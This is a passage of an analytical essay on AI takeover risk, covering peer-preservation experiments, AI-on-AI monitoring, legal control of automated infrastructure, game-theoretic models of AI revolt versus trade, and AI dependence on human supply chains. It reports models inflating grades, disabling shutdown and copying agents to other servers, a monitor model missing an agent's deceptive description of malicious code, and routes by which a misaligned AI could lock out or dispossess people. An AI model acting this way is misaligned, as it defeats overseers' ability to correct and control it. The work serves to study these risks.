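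*Peer Preservation in LLMs* (2026) repeated part of an earlier study by Potter and colleagues, testing one model from each of five companies (GPT-5.2, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.1 and Kimi K2.5). In some scenarios, the model had to grade another AI agent whose work was bad enough to fail, and a failing grade would shut the agent down. In others, the model managed files, including those that made up the other agent, on a server that was about to close. The researchers also gave the model a record of how well the two had worked together, with a trust score of 9.5, 5.2 or 2.1 out of 10. They ran each combination 50 times.

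The models sometimes inflated the grade, disabled the shutdown or copied the agent to another server. In most scenarios they did so more often for agents they had worked well with. The size of the effect is uncertain, because the results for Gemini 3 Flash differed from the original study's by more than 20 percentage points. More reasoning made Gemini 3 Flash protect the other agent more often, but made GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5 do so less often.

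The researchers then replaced the other agent with a human employee who would be fired for a low grade. The four models they tested this way protected the human about as much as they had protected the AI. This favours the skeptics, because it suggests that the models were partial to any good colleague and had no special loyalty to other AI systems. But it is a problem for the plan to have AI systems watch each other. In a society that depends on AI, the systems that run the grid and the banks might work together every day for years and build up the kind of record that made these models lenient. The experiment varied the relationship but not the company that had made the other agent, so it does not show whether models are stricter with a competitor's product.

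The Hugging Face investigators ran into a version of this problem. The records were too long for people to read, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, analyse most of them. It often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had given a malicious change to Hugging Face's code a harmless description, and Sol's analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators found no sign that Sol had lied to them, but they could not rule it out. A watchdog from another company would at least be less likely to share the dispositions of the model it was watching. It would also need a way to reach a person who could act on its report, which the agents in July either lacked or never looked for.

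## Legal title and formal authority over automated systems

Suppose a watchdog catches the AI system at a water works misbehaving, and its report reaches the head of the company. The law is on her side. Her company owns the pumps and the land, and people signed its contracts for electricity and chemicals. She can tell engineers to replace the system and call the police if anybody gets in their way. The system owns nothing and can't object in court. Skeptics infer that people keep control even when they hand the work to AI. If they are right, the lockout premise, which every version of the thesis depends on, is false.

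Governments can enforce some orders about AI today, as the withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 showed. But that order concerned a new model and went to a company whose staff could turn it off. An order to remove a system that has run a water supply for ten years would be harder to carry out, although the legal right to give it is just as clear.

### AI systems as non-persons

No country gives AI systems in general the legal status of a person, so an AI system can't own a pump or sue anybody. If it agrees to buy chlorine, the contract is with the person or company that uses the system. Some writers propose giving AI systems property rights, but several American states have been moving against such rights.

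In 2022, Idaho became the first state to deny legal personhood to AI. The *Personhood Status* (2023) section of the Idaho Code also denies it to animals, inanimate objects and "environmental elements". Liebman (2026) recounts in *Legislating Nonpersonhood* that the bill's sponsor warned her colleagues about orangutans with legal rights, trees that own themselves and brothels staffed by robots. In 2024, Utah passed a law forbidding government bodies to grant or recognise legal personhood for AI. An animal rights group has challenged the Utah law in court, arguing that it violates the separation of powers.

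The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) counts at least nine state legislatures that had passed or were considering laws of this kind by June 2026. The count includes North Dakota, but Liebman points out that legislators there removed the ban from the bill and passed only a general definition of "person". Tennessee's law, which FastDemocracy's *HB 849* page dates to April 2026, excludes AI, software and machines from the state code's definition of "person".

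The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* has more to do with control of infrastructure. It would bar AI systems from owning or controlling property, including bank accounts, and from serving as a company's officer, director or manager. Anything an AI system earned or managed would count as the property of the person responsible for it. The bill was still in committee in April 2026, according to the Ohio House's *House Bill 469* page.

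The Regulatory Review objects that none of these laws has an expiry date or provides for a scientific review. This objection is reasonable when the concern is how to treat AI systems that might one day be conscious. It matters much less for takeover, because a system able to seize a country's waterworks would hardly need legal personhood to do it.

### Companies without members

An AI system might get most of the benefits of personhood through a company. Bayern (2016) argues that modern American law on limited liability companies appears to permit companies with no members, whose actions depend entirely on an agreement or an algorithm. The founder would set up a company, give it some money, write an operating agreement that binds it to follow a program's decisions, and then resign as its only member. The company would remain a legal person, able to sign contracts and own things, including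 the software that makes its decisions. Häusermann's *Memberless legal entities operated by autonomous systems* describes the result as de facto legal personhood for an autonomous system, available in certain states.

Idaho's ban doesn't clearly close this route, because it doesn't change the personhood of companies. Liebman cites another legal scholar, Linda Halsey, who wants Idaho to repeal the AI part of its ban because it conflicts with the personhood of companies that AI operates. Ohio's bill would do more, since its ban on AI managers extends to any "similar role". But the bill assigns an AI system's assets to the "person" responsible for the system and counts companies as persons, so a memberless company's assets might go to the company itself.

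A company with no human members could help a misaligned system rent computers or hire people quietly. But a judge could freeze its accounts like any other company's, and legislators could require every company to have a human member. A system could also do much the same through an ordinary company whose human director always followed its advice, which no state forbids. And a system that already runs a town's pumps gains little from owning them. So limits on AI ownership mainly hinder a system that builds up resources openly, and they hardly affect one whose users have already given it control.

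### Who receives the income

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson uses ownership as part of a broader argument against gradual disempowerment. He accepts that AI may end human wages. But if AI systems earn no wages either, he argues, all income would come from capital, which people own, so people as a whole would receive everything the economy produced.

He argues that even if AI systems earn wages, competition may push those wages down to the cost of running the systems, because firms can quickly make more computers and run more copies. If it doesn't, he says, governments can tax the wages at more than 50% and give the money to people. He also sees no competitive pressure on people to hand over their capital, because an owner can let an AI invest her money unsupervised and still keep title to it.

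Davidson admits that most people could lose badly. Wages have made up about 60% of American national income for over a century, as Kulveit and colleagues note. Suppose that the richest tenth of the population earns 30% of all wages and owns 70% of all capital (invented numbers). Its share of income is then

0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 70% = 46%

If wages disappear, the richest tenth's share of income rises to 70%. People as a whole lose nothing, but the other nine-tenths see their share fall from 54% to 30%. They would also have less money for lawyers, campaigns and strikes if they wanted to contest how the owners used their AI systems.

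Kulveit and colleagues suggest that owning capital may not protect even the owners. They imagine people growing richer in absolute terms while AI systems make more and more of the decisions about what to build and buy. Davidson's investor, who leaves her AI unsupervised, could be one of these people. She holds the title and can withdraw her money whenever she likes, but until then she decides nothing. This works well for her if the AI is honest, but Davidson's claim that AI can invest people's income for them explicitly excludes sabotage by misaligned systems. The lowered-threshold thesis is about those systems, so his argument does little to rebut it. An owner whose bank runs on a misaligned AI system would have a legal claim to her money but would need someone else to enforce it.

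### How a boss with every right to decide may decide little

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), by the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole, presents a simple model of the gap between formal and effective authority. A principal, who has the right to decide, and an agent who works for her must choose one of several projects. Some of the projects would be disastrous, and nobody can tell which without studying them.

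The principal learns what she needs to know with probability E, and the agent with probability e. If she is informed, she picks the project she likes best. If only the agent is informed, he recommends his own favourite, and she approves it because a blind choice would be worse. If neither knows enough, they do nothing. The agent therefore makes the decision with probability

(1 − E)e

Suppose the town council is the principal and the AI system at the water works is the agent, with e at 0.95. If the council's engineers understand the plant well enough to judge 90% of decisions for themselves, the system decides about 10% of the time (0.1 × 0.95). If they can judge only 10%, it decides about 86% of the time (0.9 × 0.95), even though the council has the same legal rights in both cases.

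The model also gives a reason why E might fall. Let B be the benefit to the council of a good decision, and let α be the chance that the agent's favourite project is good for the council too. An uninformed council gets αeB on average and an informed one gets B, so the value of being informed is

(1 − αe)B

Understanding the plant is worth 0.55B with a mediocre human manager (e = 0.5, α = 0.9). With an excellent AI system that has the same α, it is worth only 0.145B, and the council may well decide that its engineers cost more than that. If the system is misaligned and α is 0.2, understanding the plant is worth 0.81B. But the council can act only on its estimate of α, and a misaligned system that behaves well for years will keep that estimate high. So a council can give up most of its effective authority through a budget decision that is sensible given the evidence it has.

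None of this is unique to AI. An experienced human crew can also get its way with a council that knows nothing about water. But the crew lives in the town and drinks the water, so its α is probably high.

The model is too optimistic about the automated town in one way. Aghion and Tirole assume that an informed principal gets what she wants, and that rejecting every project does no harm. But a council that knows what should happen may have nobody except the AI system to do it, and a council that rejects everything the system proposes might have no water. If m is the chance that the council can get a decision carried out against the system's resistance, the council prevails in a conflict with probability E × m. Even if E is 0.9, an m of 0.1 gives the council only a 9% chance of prevailing. The council may be in that position if its engineers can read the plant's diagrams but have never turned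 its valves.

### Suez and Abadan

In two nationalisations in the 1950s, the government had the legal power to take over a facility, but foreigners had most of the knowledge needed to run it. The old owners disputed the government's right in both cases, but the government had physical possession.

Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, nationalised the Suez Canal Company on 26 July 1956, and his men took over its offices while he was still announcing it on the radio. The owners were mostly British and French, as were many of the roughly 200 pilots who guided ships through the canal. Only about 40 pilots were Egyptian. In mid-September most of the foreign pilots left. The British and French governments expected traffic to break down, which would have supported their case that Egypt could not run the canal.

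Traffic stayed close to normal. The Egyptian pilots worked very long shifts, a few foreigners stayed, and Egypt hired replacements from several countries. Traffic stopped only when Israel, Britain and France attacked Egypt a few weeks later and Egypt blocked the canal by sinking ships in it. The attackers withdrew, largely because of American pressure, and the canal reopened under Egyptian management in 1957.

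Other sailors could learn the pilots' job quickly, and that decided the dispute over the pilots. Egypt also had seven weeks to look for replacements before the walkout, and a core of experienced pilots to teach them. Shipowners had no better route, so they kept using the canal. Many of them went on paying their fees to the old company's accounts in Europe, and Egypt let their ships through anyway. For a while, the company still collected money on its disputed title but had no control over the canal.

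Five years earlier, Iran had nationalised its oil industry, including the refinery at Abadan, then the largest in the world. The Anglo-Iranian Oil Company, about half owned by the British government, had run it. The British staff refused to work for Iran's new national oil company, and the last of them left in early October 1951. Iranian workers kept enough of the refinery going to supply their own country, but Iran could sell hardly any oil abroad.

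The big Western oil companies owned or chartered most of the world's tankers, and they replaced Iranian oil with more from Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and Iraq. Anglo-Iranian threatened to sue anyone who bought oil from Iran. In 1952 the tanker *Rose Mary* loaded Iranian oil and ended up in Aden, then a British colony, where a court awarded the oil to Anglo-Iranian. Courts in Italy and Japan ruled for buyers, but sales stayed very small. In August 1953, a coup backed by American and British intelligence overthrew the prime minister, Mohammad Mossadegh. The following year a group of Western companies took over running the industry, while Iran remained its formal owner.

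At least until the coup, the outcome at Abadan depended more on access to buyers and tankers than on knowledge of the refinery. The company's legal title also mattered, but only where judges and buyers respected it.

| | Suez, 1956 | Abadan, 1951 | Automated water works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the site | Egypt | Iran | the town |
| Warning before the operators stop work | seven weeks | some months | perhaps none |
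| Replacement operators | pilots who stayed, and new ones | enough for home demand | only if the town has kept a crew or a second system |
| What the old operators do | leave | leave | may stay and obstruct |
| Customers | ships with no better route | foreign buyers with other suppliers | residents, who need the water |

Suez is the better case for skeptics. The canal's pilots had made themselves look irreplaceable, and a determined Egyptian government replaced them within weeks. But the pilots could only withhold their work. They could not stop others from operating the canal after they left, and they had not been in charge of recruiting and training their replacements. A misaligned AI system might be able to lock people out of the systems it runs, and it might be in charge of selecting and training its own replacements.

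Abadan supports a different skeptical argument, that a misaligned system that seized a factory would struggle to profit from it if banks refused its payments and judges treated every sale as void. This would hinder a system that needs money, but not one that controls the water, because its customers can't shop elsewhere. The town could also face Iran's problem. Iran had the plant but lost because other people controlled what the plant depended on. A council that retakes its water works might find that different AI systems order the chemicals, pay the suppliers and supply the power. If those systems cooperated with the one that had run the water works, the council would have to take back several services at once.

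### Officials who only sign

Kulveit and colleagues extend the problem from a single plant to the state. They describe politicians who ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to word them and even what the existing law is. AI systems also carry out most of the law. People still vote and "nominally maintain sovereignty", and oversight boards still meet. But a board that wants to examine a decision may need another AI system to explain it.

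In Aghion and Tirole's terms, these officials have a low E. Their position may be even worse than that suggests, because what they do know comes from the agent. In the model, a minister who reads an accurate summary of nine decisions out of ten is well informed. But if a misaligned system chooses which decision to leave out, it may omit the only one that matters.

Police commanders might have the same difficulty. Kulveit and colleagues point out that human police and soldiers can refuse an order, which limits what a government can do to its people. They worry that automation will remove this limit. Automated police might also fail a government trying to protect its people. If a court ordered the seizure of a power station from a misaligned AI system, drones running on the same model might have to carry out the order.

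Davidson finds nominal sovereignty much less alarming. He thinks that if AI systems are well aligned, politicians would be wrong to insist on doing the work themselves, which he compares to letting a ten-year-old make big decisions. He also argues that people with formal power would want truthful AI advisers, who would warn them if they were losing control. Because only a few governments and companies lead in AI, their leaders could coordinate to prevent that loss. He expects people with formal power over the state to keep it, although everyone else might lose influence to them.

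This is a good reply to the claim that leaders will slide into irrelevance without noticing, since leaders are few and have strong interests at stake. But he grants that human wealth and formal power protect people much less if alignment isn't solved. An official whose supposedly truthful adviser is secretly misaligned does not get the warning. Both sides could therefore agree that formal authority works well over aligned systems. It works over a misaligned system only if officials have a source of information and a means of action that the system does not control.

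Sienicki and Sienicki describe a difficulty that remains even when officials are fully informed. An organisation may keep its legal authority over a system and its physical access to it, yet find it very hard to intervene because it has no workable alternative. Hospital managers might be free to enter the server room and switch a system off, but rightly refuse because patients would die. They could also stop one system and find that the harmful activity continues because other systems have already acted on its output.

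Sienicki and Sienicki divide an intervention into detecting a problem, understanding it, deciding what to do and acting. Legal authority settles who may decide. It contributes much less to the other steps, although a law can require inspections and give inspectors access. The steps can overlap, and some safeguards work without them. For example, a mechanical limit on chlorine dosing protects residents even if nobody has noticed a problem. The paper also says that dependence need not make intervention harder. Independent fallbacks, people who still know the work and tested procedures for switching all make it easier.

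### When an order changes what happens at the plant

Suppose the council of the automated town orders an end to the AI system's control of the pumps. The order is legally valid, but the system has no legal duties, so the council has to address the order to the engineers at the plant, the company that runs the computers and perhaps the police. If the engineers receive their instructions through software that the system manages, they may get a different order or none. A councillor can avoid that problem by driving to the plant and delivering the order in person.

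The engineers then need a way to take control without going through the system, such as valves that turn by hand and a switch that physically disconnects the computers. If every door and valve can be operated only through the software, the engineers may have to break equipment, which lengthens the next stage.

After that, the result depends mostly on how quickly the water supply can be restored. The town can last three days without piped water. If a crew or a second system can restore the supply in one day, residents are inconvenienced but the council's order stands. If restoration takes three weeks, the council will be under heavy pressure by the end of the third day to let the system back on, and it may withdraw an order that nobody ever disputed its right to give. A legal order is therefore likely to change what happens at the plant only if somebody outside the system knows that the order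 is needed, people can carry it out without the system's help, they can restore the supply before the town can no longer manage without it, and the plant's suppliers and banks will deal with the new operators.

The staffed town already meets most of these conditions because its crew knows the plant and operates the valves. The automated town has the same property law, council and police. Legal title alone can't be the bottleneck that skeptics need, because its value falls as the town loses the ability to act on it. Skeptics can fairly claim that people start with every right they need, and would lose effective authority only through neglect or an active effort to take it from them. That puts them in a better position than a country that has to win its rights first.

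A council's legal authority is also most useful before it has to give such an order. While the system is behaving well and the town has water, the council can demand separate controls, outside inspections and regular practice at running the plant by hand. Ohio's bill includes a modest duty of this sort, requiring owners to keep proper oversight and control of AI systems that could affect public safety. It doesn't specify how quickly an owner must be able to run a plant without its AI system. A rule that set a time limit, and required owners to show in a drill that they could meet it, would protect the automated town better than a ban on AI personhood.

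## Whether AI systems would have reason to respect human property

A court order does little to stop an AI system that controls the only water supply, but the law might also affect the system's incentives. Shopkeepers rarely join a riot, even when no police are present, because looting threatens their own shops. If AI systems earned wages and owned property, they might have a similar reason to respect people's property.

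This argument is compatible with the lowered-threshold thesis, because owning property would affect whether AI systems chose to attempt a takeover, not whether they could succeed. A society with a low takeover threshold would still be much safer if the systems able to cross it expected to end up worse off by trying. The argument requires a change in the law, since AI systems own nothing today.

### Why each side might attack first

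*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026), by a law professor and a philosopher, uses game theory to analyze what a misaligned AI would do if it had some chance of defeating humanity but couldn't be sure of winning. The AI's owner may delete or retrain it at any time, and has a commercial reason to do so if another AI would serve the company better. Either would end the AI's pursuit of its own goal, so Salib and Goldstein count an ordinary shutdown as an attack by people. They define an attack by the AI as anything that permanently stops people from pursuing their goals.

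| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, people 0 |
| AI leaves people alone | AI 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If people attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. If people leave it alone, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. The AI therefore does better by attacking, whatever people do, and the same is true for people. In this prisoner's dilemma, both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although peace would have given them 3,000 each.

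The numbers are invented and only their order matters, but that order is also an assumption, which holds only if striking first brings a large advantage. Today's AI systems would lose even if they struck first, and Salib and Goldstein accept that their model doesn't apply to such systems.

Threatening to punish the AI doesn't help, because it already expects people to shut it down. A promise not to delete it works for some payoffs but fails if those payoffs change slightly. If a lone attacker got 3,999 instead of 5,000, people who exploit the AI would have to give it more than 1,000 to keep it obedient, and they would end up with less than the 3,000 they could get by leaving it alone. The two sides also can't sign a contract not to destroy each other, because a successful attack would leave no court to enforce it.

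### What repeated trade adds

Salib and Goldstein propose giving such AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. An AI could then design a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it liked. Each deal is small enough for a court to enforce and is worth 3 to each side. Unlike an attack, which can happen only once, deals can continue indefinitely, and after 1,667 of them each side has earned 5,001.

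| | People attack | People keep trading |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, people 0 |
| AI keeps trading | AI 0, people 5,000 | more than 5,000 each |

An AI now does better by trading if it expects people to keep trading too. But this assumes that it values distant deals as much as present ones and that nothing interrupts them. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting the future would generally just mean that more deals were needed, but this is true only if the discounting is mild. Suppose each deal has a chance c of being the last, perhaps because the company replaces the AI. The expected value of trading is then 3/c, which exceeds 5,000 only if c is below 0.06%. At one deal a day, that is about a 20% chance each year that trade will end. A model that expects its company to replace it within months would gain more by attacking, unless its new rights prevented the replacement.

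Mutual attack also remains a stable outcome. Let V be the value of lasting trade to the AI, and q the chance, in its estimate, that people will trade and not attack. Trading is better for it if

q > 1,000 / (V − 4,000)

The AI must be 91% confident in people if V is 5,100, but only 17% confident if V is 10,000. Salib and Goldstein therefore want to grant the rights before any AI is dangerous, to show, by giving something up, that people intend to trade.

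Human conflicts offer some evidence that trade encourages peace. Salib and Goldstein cite research that found less religious violence today in Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims. They also cite a review that found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as with conflict. But trade does not guarantee peace, since Britain and Germany were important trading partners when they went to war in 1914.

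People must also have something to sell, and Salib and Goldstein argue that they might, even if AI were better at everything. Suppose an AI is short of computer chips, an hour of chip time is worth 100 to it when spent on research, and steering a robot to repair a server would take an hour of chip time. If a technician will do the repair in exchange for something the AI values at 10, the AI gains 90 by hiring her. This gain increases with the value of the AI's research.

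This works only if feeding and housing the technician doesn't use up whatever the AI is short of. That holds if the AI is short of chips, but not if it is short of electricity. Salib and Goldstein concede that an AI short of energy would do better to seize the power stations and let people starve. Even without a shortage, human work might be worth much less than they hope. If each deal were worth 0.3 instead of 3, the chance of an interruption would have to be ten times smaller for trade to remain the better choice.

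### Property when people do no useful work

Guive Assadi, in *The case for AI property rights*, tries to show that AI systems would respect human property even if people did nothing but live off their investments. His argument has five main premises:

1. Secure property is a shared convention. Owners keep to it largely because nobody would work or invest much if seizure became normal.
2. AI systems hold property under the same convention as people and have come to rely on it.
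3. If AI systems seized everything people owned, other owners would fear that they were next.
4. No AI system can revolt alone, so each would need partners who might later turn on it.
5. A system with almost any goal can therefore achieve more by working and trading than by a revolt that might fail and would damage the economy.

Assadi's main example is Alaska, where private and state property is worth roughly a trillion dollars. The other 49 states could change the constitution to take it and could easily win a war over it. He thinks they refrain mainly because taking all of it would destroy trust in property everywhere. He applies the same reasoning to the "paperclip maximizer", a stock example of a misaligned AI whose only goal is to get paperclips, and argues that it could get a job and buy them.

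A very capable AI might not expect to lose its own property after humans lose theirs. Assadi answered this point in *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, an interview with Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP. He argued that AI systems that still do useful work would know that newer models may make them obsolete, so they would oppose a rule that owners lose everything once they stop being useful. The best systems might have nothing to fear, he said, but the weaker ones they employed could respond with a kind of general strike.

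Whether the economic damage from seizing human property would deter AI systems depends on how much people own. Suppose people receive 5% of all income as owners. If AI systems seize their property and the resulting fear shrinks the economy by 10%, the AI systems' income falls from 95% of the original total to 90%. If people receive 60%, the same seizure raises the AI systems' income from 40% to 90%. AI systems gain from seizure if the economy shrinks by less than the share people were receiving. Human owners are therefore most at risk in the world that optimists about capital hope for, where people do none of the work and collect nearly all the income.

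Economies can shrink that much. Assadi points out that Russian industrial output fell by about 80% after the Bolsheviks nationalised industry and requisitioned grain. But Russia was also fighting a civil war, and the Bolsheviks took property from almost every kind of owner. Taking it from only one group might frighten other owners much less.

### A convention that leaves people out

In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that AI systems could respect each other's property and ignore ours. They compare this to a farmer, who doesn't get a reputation as a thief for taking eggs from his hens. They also imagine a city whose laws let mice own most of the property and make all the big decisions, and predict that the human residents would soon be in charge. AI systems might be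 able to inspect each other's minds, or jointly build a new system that they all trusted. They would then not need to judge a partner's honesty by how it treats people.

Assadi doubts that AI systems will cooperate so smoothly. Neural networks are hard to read, even for the systems that run on them, and a party that helps build a shared enforcer could hide a back door in it. He also rejects the comparison with animals, which can't understand an offer, let alone a contract. He thinks a better comparison is a man who sells ice cream on a beach. Amazon doesn't take the man's cart, even though he doesn't understand its software or corporate structure.

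However, the ice cream seller has protection that people might lack against AI systems. The police would stop Amazon from robbing him, and the voters who control the police include millions of people with as little power as he has. The example shows that unequal owners can live under one law when somebody else enforces it, but not that the stronger owner would respect the weaker one's property if it ran the police.

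On AXRP, Filan also raised the treatment of animals with Assadi. If the strong refrained from harming the weak for fear of being harmed next, people who expect AI to surpass them should treat weaker creatures well, to set a good example. But as far as Filan knows, most people who work on AI risk still eat meat. Assadi replied that animals don't follow any rule against killing, so people break no mutual agreement by killing them, and that most people have never thought about future AI systems. Both replies are reasonable, but neither explains why people who have thought about such systems still eat meat.

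Human history has closer cases, such as the removal of the Cherokees. They farmed, had a written constitution and had signed treaties with the United States. In 1832, Georgia gave much of their land to white citizens by lottery, and in 1838 the army drove most of the remaining Cherokees west. Assadi considers the removal a mistake that hurt the United States, because it gave other tribes less reason to trust American promises. But that distrust affected dealings with other tribes. White farmers had no reason to think that Georgia would give away their land next, since everyone understood which group the policy targeted.

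Uganda's expulsion of its Asian residents in 1972 fits Assadi's view better. Idi Amin's government gave many of their businesses to soldiers and supporters. Many of these failed, and the economy suffered badly. But the Asians had run much of the country's trade, so Uganda lost their skills as well as its reputation, whereas a country that expelled people who only collected dividends would lose no skills.

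The cases suggest that expropriators lose least when their victims are easy to tell apart from other owners and do little useful work. Both would be true of people in a fully automated economy. Assadi's best answer is that AI systems will enter the economy gradually and work in organisations that also include people. It would then be harder to target people alone, because nobody could seize people's share of a jointly owned company without disrupting the rest. He adds that denying AI systems rights would itself divide them from people, by giving all AI systems the same grievance.

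Assadi's answer depends on slow progress in AI. He puts the chance of an explosive, software-driven improvement at 5 to 10%, but this is a personal estimate based on data he calls extremely noisy. If one system could defeat everyone else on its own, premise 4 would be false and the system would have no partners to reassure.

### Taking property by changing the law

AI systems might also acquire people's property legally, by getting the law changed. Assadi again responds with the example of Alaska, since the other states could change the law to take its property and don't. But that example involves taking everything from one state at once. Legislatures often redistribute property in smaller steps without making other owners afraid.

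Between 1604 and 1914, for example, the British Parliament passed more than 5,000 enclosure acts, which turned common land and open fields in England into private holdings. People with recognised legal rights usually received some land in exchange, but many poor villagers who had grazed a cow on the common only by custom got nothing. Larger landowners had no reason to be alarmed, because the acts gave them clearer title to their own land.

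AI advisers could recommend a tax on idle land, then a limit on inheritance, then a fee for unused shares. Each measure might have a sensible justification, and none would look like theft. Salib and Goldstein observe that governments rarely tax foreign companies to ruin, even though those companies can't vote, because the governments want to keep their business. The same incentive would protect people only as long as somebody wanted what they had to offer.

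### How dependence changes the calculation

As AI does more of the economy's work, AI systems that earn wages have more to lose from disorder. But a revolt is also more likely to succeed and harms the winners less, because there are fewer human workers who can shut down trains and power stations, as German strikers did in 1920.

Salib and Goldstein give a simple example of what fighting costs. If each side has an even chance of winning and the war destroys 20% of everything, each can expect only 40% of the original total, so it should accept any peace that gives it more. More generally, let p be the chance that a revolt succeeds, d the share of the economy that it destroys, and s the share that AI systems receive in peacetime. If the losers get nothing, a revolt pays when

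p(1 − d) > s

Some invented figures show how the balance can shift:

| Society | Chance of success (p) | Share destroyed (d) | Expected gain from revolt | AI's share in peace (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People do most of the work | 2% | 60% | 0.8% | 5% |
| AI does most of it, with good fallbacks | 10% | 60% | 4% | 40% |
| AI does most of it, without fallbacks | 70% | 30% | 49% | 40% |

The two automated societies use the same amount of AI and pay it the same share, but only one has fallbacks. In that society, AI systems have ten times as much to gain from peace as from revolt. In the other, they can expect to gain more from revolt. So integration can make AI systems more peaceful, but lock-in can undo the effect.

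Under today's law, AI systems receive no share, so the last column would be close to zero in every row. Growing dependence then makes revolt more attractive without giving them any savings to lose, though a system might still value the job it does.

Paying AI systems could also raise p, because they could spend their savings on computers, weapons or political influence. Salib and Goldstein would attach duties to the new rights, such as a ban on improving their own abilities without human oversight and a requirement to report how they use computing power. Somebody would have to enforce these duties, and would face the same problem as the council that can't act against its own water works.

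Fallbacks can also cause mistrust. An AI that sees engineers practising how to run the plant without it might conclude that they intend to replace it, and become less confident that people will keep trading with it. Monthly drills that began before the system arrived would probably cause less mistrust than drills that start suddenly.

How much reason AI systems would have to respect human property depends largely on whether they could keep their own wealth after a revolt. A system with savings in a human-run bank and contracts enforced by human judges would lose most of that wealth if it helped overthrow the people who honour those claims. If it instead owned power stations and data centres, it would still have them after a revolt, as long as it could keep them running.

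AI systems would have more reason to respect human property if people ran the institutions that protect it. Where human clerks keep the land register and human judges settle disputes, AI systems can't turn against people without losing those services. But if AI systems ran the registers, banks and courts, they could delete the human owners from the records and go on enforcing contracts among themselves.

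## How far AI systems depend on human labour and supply

People build, fuel and repair the machines that AI systems run on, so an AI that attacked people would also be attacking its own suppliers. Even an AI that removed human owners from the land register would still need people to repair its power station. Skeptics can use this need for human labour and supplies against the staying-power premise. The need could also be the bottleneck they are looking for, but only if it is just as great in a society that depends on AI as in one that doesn't.

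### What keeps a model running

A trained model is a very large file of numbers that does nothing until computers run it. The biggest models run in data centres full of GPUs, chips that do many calculations at once. These computers need several things from outside, some much more urgently than others. The times below are rough and vary a lot between sites.

| What the computers need | Who provides it | How soon they stop without it |
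|---|---|---|
| Electricity | power station crews, grid controllers, line workers, fuel drivers | minutes on batteries, then often a day or two on diesel |
| Cooling | technicians who look after pumps and chillers | minutes |
| Network | technicians who repair switches and cables | at once for distant users, though local copies keep running |
| Spare parts | technicians, warehouse staff, truck drivers | months or years |
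| New chips | miners, chip factory engineers, ships' crews | years |

In a January 2026 post, Cotra describes the steps needed to make and run new chips. Miners dig up very pure quartz, factories turn it into silicon wafers, and other factories use lithography machines to etch chips into the wafers. Builders then put up data centres for the chips and power stations to supply them. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, adds in an essay that only a few companies can do each step of chip production. These companies are spread around the world, and their engineers learn much of the job by working alongside someone who already knows it.

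Even a small group of computers needs regular maintenance. *LLM360 K2* (2025) describes a training run on 480 GPUs that had hardware problems almost every week. The team kept four spare servers for the 60 in use and swapped one in whenever a server failed.

### An AI that killed everyone

Yudkowsky compared losing a conflict with a very capable AI to everybody on Earth dropping dead in the same second. AI Impacts replied in an essay that an AI that killed everyone would probably doom itself too, because nobody would be left to run the power grid or make GPUs, so doing this would be foolish for an AI with long-term goals.

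The essay considers several ways out for the AI. It might work out how to do all the jobs itself, but it could not be sure of that without practice, and robot hands as good as ours would not give it the skills of a chip engineer. It might practise beforehand, but people would find it much easier to notice an AI making chips than to notice that it was hiding its goals. It might force or persuade the workers to carry on, but it would need the cooperation of specialists in many countries. Or it might not care about surviving. In that case, the essay replies, it probably has no long-term goals, and so has less reason to seize control in the first place. (The essay does admit that some people commit murder-suicide.)

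The reply about practice is weaker than it looks, because an AI could practise openly, with its owners' encouragement. Companies want AI to make chips and run power stations because that would be cheaper and faster, and Cotra expects them to race to automate this work as soon as AI can do it.

RAND, an American research organisation, studied the same question in a 2025 report on extinction. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* His team looked at nuclear war, engineered diseases and climate change, and concluded that an AI would need four things to wipe people out:

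- the objective of causing extinction
- control of the physical systems that create the threat, such as chemical plants
- the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide what it was doing for long enough
- the ability to carry on without people to support it

The team included the last of these capabilities because an initial attack would probably leave survivors. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would spare more than 800,000, and a few thousand could eventually repopulate the species. The AI would have to kill the survivors while the society that had maintained it collapsed. Vermeer thinks somebody could plausibly build an AI with all four capabilities, perhaps by accident.

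Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* objects that an AI which already had control would be in no hurry and could use people to carry out its plans. That seems right. RAND deliberately considered only extinction, so its fourth requirement applies to an AI that wants everybody dead. An AI that wants control and is content to keep people alive and working doesn't have to meet that requirement.

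### How long the chips would last

Meta has published figures that give a rough idea of how long the chips could run if people stopped replacing them. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), a training run on 16,384 GPUs stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days. Meta put 148 of these interruptions down to faulty GPUs and 72 to the GPUs' memory, which makes 220. If every one of these faults had destroyed a GPU, the loss over a year would have been

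(220 / 16,384) × (365 / 54) ≈ 9.1%

At a steady loss of 9% a year, a share of 0.91ᵗ still works after t years, and half the GPUs are gone when

t = ln 0.5 / ln 0.91 ≈ 7.3 years

Meta's figures are slightly inconsistent. The report counts 148 interruptions from faulty GPUs but also gives their share as 30.1%, which would be 126 interruptions and imply a half-life of about eight years. The count of 148 is probably right, because the counts add up to the stated total of 419, while the percentages add up to only about 95%. AI Impacts gives GPUs a similar working life of five to seven years.

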